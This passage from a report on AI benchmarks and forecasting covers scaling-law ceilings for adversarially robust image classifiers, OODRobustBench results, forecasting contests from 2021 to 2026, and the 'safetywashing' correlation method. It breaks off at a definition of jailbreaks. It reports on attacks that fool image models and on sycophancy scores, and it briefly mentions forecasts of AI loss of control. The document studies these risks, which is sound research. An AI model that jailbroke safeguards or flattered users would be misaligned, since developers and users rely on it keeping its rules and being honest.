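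These scores, which people forecast in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, are difficult to extrapolate by date. A straight line from 2018 to 2024 rises 4.9 points a year and reaches 90 percent in 2027. A line from 2021 to 2024 rises 2.4 points a year and reaches 90 percent around 2031. The steeper line gives about 79 percent for 2025, four points more than Wu and colleagues achieved. Neither line shows whether 90 percent is possible.

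### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, estimated the ceiling from the training inputs instead of the calendar. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, the type of network behind most of the records, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. The networks had 6 to 316 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The team also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance *F* between generated and real pictures, where 0 is a perfect match. Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images can be written

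*L = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + F)^ε*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The fitted values are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, *α* = 0.24, *β* = 0.23, *ζ* = −0.28 and *ε* = 0.16. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third depends only on image quality, so it remains however much anyone spends. A second fitted line converts loss into accuracy:

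*accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L*

Putting numbers into the two formulas gives the following predictions. The best real generator had an *F* of 1.65.

| Case | Loss | Predicted robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 record model (366 million parameters, 500 million training images) | 0.695 | 73.6 |
| Ten times the computing power | 0.663 | 76.0 |
| Unlimited network and data, *F* = 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7 |
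| 10^30 operations, *F* = 0 | 0.494 | 88.7 |
| Unlimited network and data, *F* = 0 | 0.480 | 89.8 |

The record model trained on some of its 300 million generated images more than once, so the table counts 500 million. Its actual score was 73.71 percent, close to the prediction, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The formula predicts accuracy under an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack and usually leaves scores about one point higher, and the real model also trained on some original photographs.

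The last row is the published plateau of about 90 percent, which assumes perfect generated images. With the image generators of 2024, the ceiling is about 84 percent. Progress towards either figure is slow, since a tenfold increase in computing power adds 2.4 points and the next adds only 1.8.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90 percent, and that matching them would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is around 700 million times what their record model needed, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They conclude that the field needs better methods and cannot rely on scale alone.

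### How far to trust the extrapolation

The law accurately predicted the losses of models trained on two sets of generated images left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the computing power used to train it. The team tested this by training a network with the same computing power but less than a third as many parameters, and it scored 71.59 percent, compared with 70.69 for the older model.

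Those tests cover models close to the ones in the fit. The formula gives about 71 percent for the largest network with the most data in the fit, so the plateau is almost 20 points beyond the evidence. The conversion from loss to accuracy is particularly doubtful that far out. It uses a straight line that reaches 100 percent accuracy at a loss of 0.34, so the real relationship must bend somewhere. If it starts to bend before the loss falls to 0.48, the ceiling is not 89.8 percent, even if the loss formula is exactly right.

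The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more complex formula that could handle the lowest-quality generated images, which the main formula fitted badly. Its estimate of the lowest possible loss was 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion to accuracy, the ceiling drops to 86.8 percent.

The other weakness is that the law describes one kind of network and one training recipe. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer and a different optimiser. Trained for as long as the 2023 WideResNet, a transformer with a third of its parameters scored 71.31 percent, compared with the WideResNet's 70.69. A larger transformer trained five times as long reached 74.97 percent. The design therefore gave a small advantage, and most of the improvement came from more computing power, much as the law would suggest. But 74.97 percent is too far below the plateau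 to confirm or refute it.

The law is most reliable for forecasting the slow rise over the next few points. The figure of 10^30 operations is based on 2024 methods, and more efficient training could reduce it greatly. A forecast for a particular year would also require guessing how much computing power researchers will use on a problem that few now seem to be submitting entries for.

### When the attack changes the right answer

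A ceiling below 100 percent might come from the mathematics of the fit or from the test itself. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their record model misclassified. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the three people then classified the original pictures.

The people were right on about 64 percent of the attacked pictures, about 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have been right on all 7,371 pictures the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46 percent. In some pictures, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In others, it had changed the image so that, for example, a horse looked like a dog.

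The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures, or 7.3 percent of the test set, were invalid. For 39 percent of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. To score 100 percent on the benchmark, a model would have to give such pictures labels that most people disagree with, such as "horse" for a picture in which they see a dog.

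The benchmark's practical ceiling is therefore in the low 90s or just below, and the raw score understates how close the best models are to it. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the record model's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people to 96.46 percent.

The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau is less impressive than it looks. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures can only raise their score. They also got about 11 percent of the originals wrong, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. The set of invalid pictures depends on the model, since AutoAttack made them by attacking this particular one. Earlier research cited by the team found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the ceiling may fall as models improve. Removing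 the same 727 pictures from every future test would not solve the problem.

### Attacks on unfamiliar images

RobustBench tests models on attacked pictures from the same source as their training data. In use, a model might face an attacker and a distribution shift together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models on that combination in *OODRobustBench*. They attacked pictures from rebuilt test sets, pictures in other styles and pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Separately, they attacked pictures from the same source as the training data, using six methods that the models had not trained against. Two of these methods limited the change to each pixel or to the image as a whole. The other four recoloured the image, warped it or made changes that were small by a measure of visual similarity.

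Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 points on average under each kind of shift. Three of the models show the range:

| Robust accuracy, % | Familiar images and attack | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model of 2023 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Hypersphere embedding (2020) | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| Fast adversarial training (2020) | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The leading model was 27 points ahead of fast adversarial training on the standard test, 19 points ahead on shifted images and only 11 points ahead against unfamiliar attacks. Hypersphere embedding, a change to how the network compares images with classes, ranked 70th on the standard test but third when Li and colleagues averaged results on shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

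For most image shifts, robust accuracy followed a straight line, as ordinary accuracy did, with an *R²* above 0.9. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, it would have 66 percent robust accuracy on shifted images and 52 percent against unfamiliar attacks. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each value by up to 4/255, it would have only 43 percent on shifted images.

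Even these predictions are probably too high for existing methods, because a model cannot be perfectly robust if some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Based on the first and last rows of the table, each additional point on the standard test goes with about 0.7 more points on shifted images. If the ceiling on the standard test were 90 percent instead of 100, the predicted 66 percent would fall to about 59. The lines also average over very different cases. On ImageNet pictures with simulated fog, ten more points of standard robustness brought only about one more point of robustness.

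Some models lost far more robust accuracy than average. One lost 46 points when the pictures contained Gaussian noise, while the typical loss was 9. Robustness to accidental damage also gave almost no protection against attackers. The top method on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions was 83.5 percent accurate on shifted pictures, but only 1.0 percent accurate on unshifted pictures under attack.

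### Whether tiny pixel changes matter

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* objects that real attackers need not keep to tiny changes, and the results from OODRobustBench considerably strengthen that objection. Standard robust accuracy predicted robustness to larger pixel changes well and to recolouring fairly well, but it had almost no correlation with robustness to warping or to one of the attacks limited by visual similarity. Six years of rising scores are therefore very weak evidence that models have become harder to fool by those two methods. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use.

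Bartoldson and colleagues instead find the same scores worrying for large general-purpose models, which have far more possible inputs and are much more expensive to train. CIFAR-10 is a toy problem with ten classes and a precisely defined attacker, yet after years of work the best defence still fails on a quarter of the pictures.

Part of their argument is purely logical. If an attacker may use tiny changes or anything else, a model's robust accuracy cannot be higher than it is against tiny changes alone. A low score on the simple test therefore rules out a high score for the same model on any harder test that also allows tiny changes. The benchmark is better at revealing weakness than at certifying safety, because a model with a high score may still fail against other attacks.

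Results from small image classifiers apply to other systems only by analogy, however, and attacks on language models use words, which have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. The simple test is also harsher than many real situations, because the attacker has the model's weights. GPT-4 correctly classified 44 percent of the pictures that had fooled the record model, since the attack had targeted a different network. An attacker with GPT-4's own weights would probably have fooled it more often, so how much protection a model needs depends partly on how secure its weights are.

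## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores since 2021

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI benchmark scores months or years ahead and then compared the predictions with the results. In the first contest, scores on two language benchmarks far exceeded the forecasts, while a robustness score fell slightly short of them. Forecasters have since improved at predicting capability scores, but less so at predicting AI's effects. Robustness has no similar record because later organisers have concentrated on capability.

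### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group opened its contest on Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best score that any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks:

- MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level
- Something Something v2, a test of video recognition
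- CIFAR-10 under attack, the robustness task that RobustBench tracks

Two further questions concerned computing power. Each of the six questions had $5,000 in prizes, and the combined prizes for each forecast year rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Steinhardt estimated that the average contestant would earn only about $80 per benchmark over the four years, which may have limited the effort contestants made.

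| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022, % | Result, % | Difference, points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 | no |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 | yes |

The highest score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened. Steinhardt was surprised that contestants expected 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Google's Minerva model came within two points of the 2025 forecast in 2022. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants, but he had no record of their predictions to check.

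If the four questions had been independent, two or more results would have fallen outside a calibrated group's 90 percent intervals only about 5 percent of the time. But the same advances in language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses would be.

### What a narrow forecast costs

One common proper scoring rule charges a penalty of *−ln p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose two people divide their probability among ten-point bands of MATH scores:

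| Forecaster | Probability of 10–20% | Probability of 50–60% | Penalty if the score is 10–20% | Penalty if the score is 50–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 6.91 |
| Wide | 50% | 5% | 0.69 | 3.00 |

The narrow forecaster does better by 0.59 when the score lands where both forecasters expected it, but worse by 3.91 when it lands between 50 and 60. One result in that range therefore cancels the advantage from more than six years of expected results.

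Hypermind's software made wide forecasts difficult by capping the standard deviation on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, complained about the cap, but he had made his MATH forecast narrower than the software allowed. He thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. He gave a 40 percent chance that, with a better interface, his 90 percent interval for MMLU would have included the result.

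A separate forecast also suggests that the cap does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026 using software without a cap. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

Lifland came 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, and he analyses his errors in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022). He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew attention to language models. He also gave too little weight to the history of similar benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE, where models beat the human score in about 18 months. His record on the forecasting site Metaculus shows a related weakness. His yes-or-no forecasts there were close to calibrated, but on numerical questions the true value fell in the far tails of his distributions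 too often.

### Whether safety fell behind

Steinhardt called the robustness result "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The MMLU result supports what he said about capabilities, at least for language models. His conclusion about safety depends on one benchmark in one year.

The contrast with MATH also depended on a coincidence, because Google released Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier, the MATH record was about 7 percent, below the forecast of 12.7 percent. If the contest had closed then, scores on one capability benchmark and one robustness benchmark would have fallen short of the forecasts, while scores on the other two capability benchmarks would have exceeded them.

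The robustness record of 66.6 percent was set in March 2021, five months before the contest opened, and had not changed since, so a forecast of no change would have been correct. The result was also inside the contestants' 90 percent interval, so they had given a shortfall of this size a reasonable chance. If exactly one of four benchmarks falls short by luck, there is a one in four chance that it will be the robustness benchmark.

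Later records give Steinhardt's reading more support, at least for this benchmark. The record did not pass 70.4 percent, the forecast for 2022, until 2023. A contestant who expected the forecast first-year gain of 3.8 points to repeat every year would have predicted 74.2 percent for 2023, 78.0 for 2024 and 81.8 for 2025, when the best scores were about 71, 74 and 75. Those predictions are illustrative, not the crowd's own forecasts for those years. Steinhardt's 2023 review scored only MATH and MMLU.

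The score may have risen slowly partly because there were few entries, though neglected weaknesses still leave systems open to attack. It is also a poor measure of safety in general, since it covers only tiny changes to pictures and doesn't measure whether language models follow their developers' rules.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH score reached 69.6 percent, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both scores were within the range he expected.

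He also checked whether his reasons had been right. OpenAI researchers had set the MATH record with a version of GPT-4 that they trained further on mathematics. He estimated that about 6 points of the gain came from a larger and better-trained starting model, and about 8 from further training on step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers had intended that further training only to make the solutions easier to read.

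Steinhardt had expected most of these improvements but had overlooked two things. Larger models usually train on more data too, which raises accuracy further. A new record holder can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. OpenAI's model, for example, used 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text in its extra training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. On MMLU, the gain came mainly from scaling up a general-purpose model, as he had predicted.

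A forecaster who understood the technology well could still have missed by 10 points by misjudging which results would count. The same OpenAI work included a better way of choosing among several candidate answers, which added about 10 points to the MATH score. That gain did not count because the researchers had trained the method on data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3 percent with a tool that let it write and run code, but the question did not allow calculators.

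Steinhardt then ranked the available forecasts. He placed himself level with the Metaculus crowd, followed by two groups from another tournament, AI experts and then superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions). Hypermind came last. Its contestants had a month longer than he did, and he had publicly called their MMLU forecast too low, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. They did better than he did on MATH, where their distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

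This ranking was partly provisional because the other tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt therefore compared its forecasts with Metaculus forecasts from mid-2023. These gave a 50 percent chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile.

Sarma and colleagues say machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year. That comparison has no proper baseline, because Steinhardt's impression of experts in the first year came from informal conversations. He suggests that experts may have done better partly because they were now giving formal predictions with money at stake, and partly because people willing to register a forecast are more likely to be good at forecasting.

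### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held different views on long-term risk. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

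The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group gave to the AI progress that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The last result is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters, % | Domain experts, % |
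|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. In green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they expect faster progress in their own fields, rather than because they know more.

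Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The organisers attribute this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The Hypermind results show how much this choice matters, since in June 2022 the no-change rule would have been exactly right about CIFAR-10 but wrong about MATH by 43 points.

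The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

Forecasters' accuracy on these questions did not show whose views on risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A correlation between short-term accuracy and estimated risk would have been some evidence about which estimates to believe, but the correlations were all close to zero.

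A likely reason is that people who disagreed about AI risk mostly agreed about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Neither side changed its views much over four months of discussion. When both sides expect similar benchmark scores, the scores can't show which side is right, however surprising they are.

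The participants were also an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the 2023 announcement cited figures from the full report showing that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities.

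Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. It also cites a 2023 analysis in which Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on a set of AI questions than on Metaculus questions overall. The large underestimates on MATH and MMLU are therefore not a reliable guide to how far, or in which direction, to correct other AI forecasts.

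### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters knew how quickly AI systems could reach high scores on new benchmarks. The website AI Digest then invited people to predict AI progress in 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

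Epoch AI compared the medians with the results. About a third of respondents also gave 80 percent intervals, and the last column shows how many of those contained the result.

| Question | Value in late 2024 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), % | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 87.0 |
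| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), % | 35 | 62 | 82 | 70.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), % | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 85.8 |
| FrontierMath, % | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 76.5 |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, % | about 0.4 | 2 | 0.625 | 73.0 |

Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the intervals contained the result, close to the 80 percent expected with good calibration. For revenue and public concern together, 65 percent did. These percentages come from hundreds of intervals but only seven results, so one surprising result can make many forecasters' intervals miss at once. The OSWorld figure may also predate a correction to its result, which was originally 66.3 percent. Still, the benchmark intervals were much better than those in Hypermind's first year.

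The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was almost perfect because the low forecasts made before the announcement offset overreactions to it.

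Among the benchmarks, respondents made their largest error on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, that some did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because those scores might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, people expected companies to compete for high scores and predicted too much progress.

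Some results were hard to interpret. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the result came from a different test than the one respondents had forecast.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the miss on revenue. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but this included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, made a better revenue forecast. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025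 Predictions*.

Respondents' median forecast was a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it had no answer.

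The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concludes that success at one-year benchmark forecasts is not evidence that human-level machines will arrive by 2030. Respondents as a group were about right on the 2025 benchmarks and expected such machines around 2030. But those who expected them later predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, a difference that chance could easily explain.

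### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. Her forecasts were somewhat too optimistic for most of the benchmarks and far too low for revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and several of them soon looked too cautious.

One of Cotra's forecasts concerned the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest reported time horizon was then just under five hours. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below 15. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

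She also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20 percent. On 13 August she scored all ten with help from two AI models, as she describes in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Likely task | Status in August | Unlikely task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 who has had 50 hours of practice | not done |
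| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | not done, but possible in 2026 |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | done in spirit |

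The Olympiad result was clear because several AI systems had perfect scores. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but the remaining doubt about the journal paper was whether they could explain the work well enough without human help.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes in ten by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. By mid-August there were two clear successes, one probable success and one in spirit. The count alone gives weaker support for her conclusion, which relies heavily on her judgement of how close the other tasks were to completion.

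In January she had also given a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5 percent chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. She did not think early successes on the ten tasks should automatically raise those estimates, since she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but they now expect somewhat faster progress on one measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

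The same groups predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, so early and late respondents had different information. The same thing happened in the 2025 survey, when OpenAI announced o3.

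### The missing robustness questions

Among these contests, only Steinhardt's included a robustness score as well as capability scores. The AI benchmarks that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored from its 2022 tournament tested capability, as did Cotra's ten tasks. None of the five benchmarks in the 2025 AI Digest survey measured robustness, and the survey's risk questions concerned how dangerous a model's abilities might be, not how well the model withstands attack.

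Sarma and colleagues call for frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would record how accurate each type of forecaster is. Including robustness in these tournaments would show whether the 2022 shortfall was part of a pattern. The organisers would need several robustness benchmarks on which researchers are still trying to improve scores, and would have to specify the permitted attacks in advance.

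## Testing whether safety scores measure more than capability

Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) compared scores on roughly 30 safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of language models. About half closely tracked capability. Among robustness benchmarks, older collections of adversarial text and images mostly tracked it too, but tests of deliberate attacks did not.

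### How capability can raise a safety score

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compares 18 open language models of different sizes that write plans for robots. The larger models produced safe plans more often, mainly because more of their plans were feasible, meaning that a robot could carry them out. The safety rate was almost exactly the share of feasible plans multiplied by a measure of safety awareness. For example, if awareness stayed at 50 percent while feasibility rose from 40 to 80 percent, the safety rate would double from 20 to 40 percent. In the actual results, awareness rose with model size, but only about a sixth as fast as feasibility.

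Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. It need not be deliberate. Besides public relations and grant applications, they mention a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. A forecaster who extrapolates a safety score that mostly tracks capability will mostly repeat the capability forecast and learn little about whether safety is keeping pace.

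### The capability score

The method has five steps:

1. Make a table with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores does not dominate.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to one, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
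4. Use each model's weighted total as its capability score.
5. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The last figure is the capabilities correlation. When there are no ties, it equals *1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))*, where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models:

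| Model | Knowledge, % | Mathematics, % | Common sense, % | Capability score | Truthfulness, % | Attacks resisted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 65 | −2.06 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 60 | −1.20 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 70 | −0.40 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 80 | 1.61 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 75 | 2.06 | 70 | 50 |

Model A's knowledge score is 20 points below the mean, and the standard deviation is 14.1, so its standardised score is −1.41. Its standardised scores on the other two tests are −1.41 and −0.71. The component multiplies the three scores by weights of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54 and adds the results, which gives A a total of −2.06. Knowledge has the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two tests. The component accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the three columns.

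The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of B and C, so *Σd²* is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For attacks resisted, *Σd²* is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. The truthfulness score here seems to measure capability, while the attack score seems to measure something else. Five models are far too few to be sure, since a random ranking would reach 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries.

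Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They analysed 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, separately from 27 base models, which are not. All the models had published weights. The first component accounted for 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models. When a reader asked why they had not averaged the benchmarks instead, one of the researchers replied that the component gives more weight to tests that separate models well, but that averages would probably lead to similar conclusions. In the example above, averaging the standardised columns produces the same ranking.

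They also compared each safety score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimated unpublished compute figures as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They had figures for 21 of the chat models. Among base models, the correlation between compute and the capability score was 0.96, although the score uses no information about training.

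### Results by area

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, is about 0.82. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another among chat models. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. These are their main results for chat models outside robustness:

| Area | Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
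|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy (not echoing the user's opinion) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |
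| Bias | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval (decisions about people) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Supervising stronger AI | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Supervising stronger AI | QuALITY (long texts) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP (biology, chemistry, hacking) | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

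Scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on tests of how models behave stayed flat or fell. More capable chat models were better at recognising moral problems but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

How closely a safety property tracks capability can depend as much on the metric as on the property. Calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when the researchers measured it with the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they used calibration error alone. The Brier score adds a model's squared calibration error to a second term, which is *p(1 − p)* for a model that is right with probability *p* on every question. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but always reports 99 percent confidence is overconfident,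 yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.098. Differences in Brier score between models therefore mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

A model scores as safer on WMDP the less it knows about dangerous subjects, which explains why WMDP scores correlate negatively with capability. Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark unsuitable for safetywashing because a company cannot raise its score by building a bigger model. But a correlation of −0.88 is as strong as one of 0.88, so among models whose developers have not removed dangerous knowledge, WMDP measures little that a capability test would not.

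GPQA is meant to supply hard questions for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. A model's own accuracy on those questions doesn't measure how well the supervision works. The high correlation between that accuracy and general capability is a good reason not to report the accuracy as a safety result, but it doesn't show that the supervision experiments are capability research.

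### Why robustness tests disagree

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. The language results below are for chat models.

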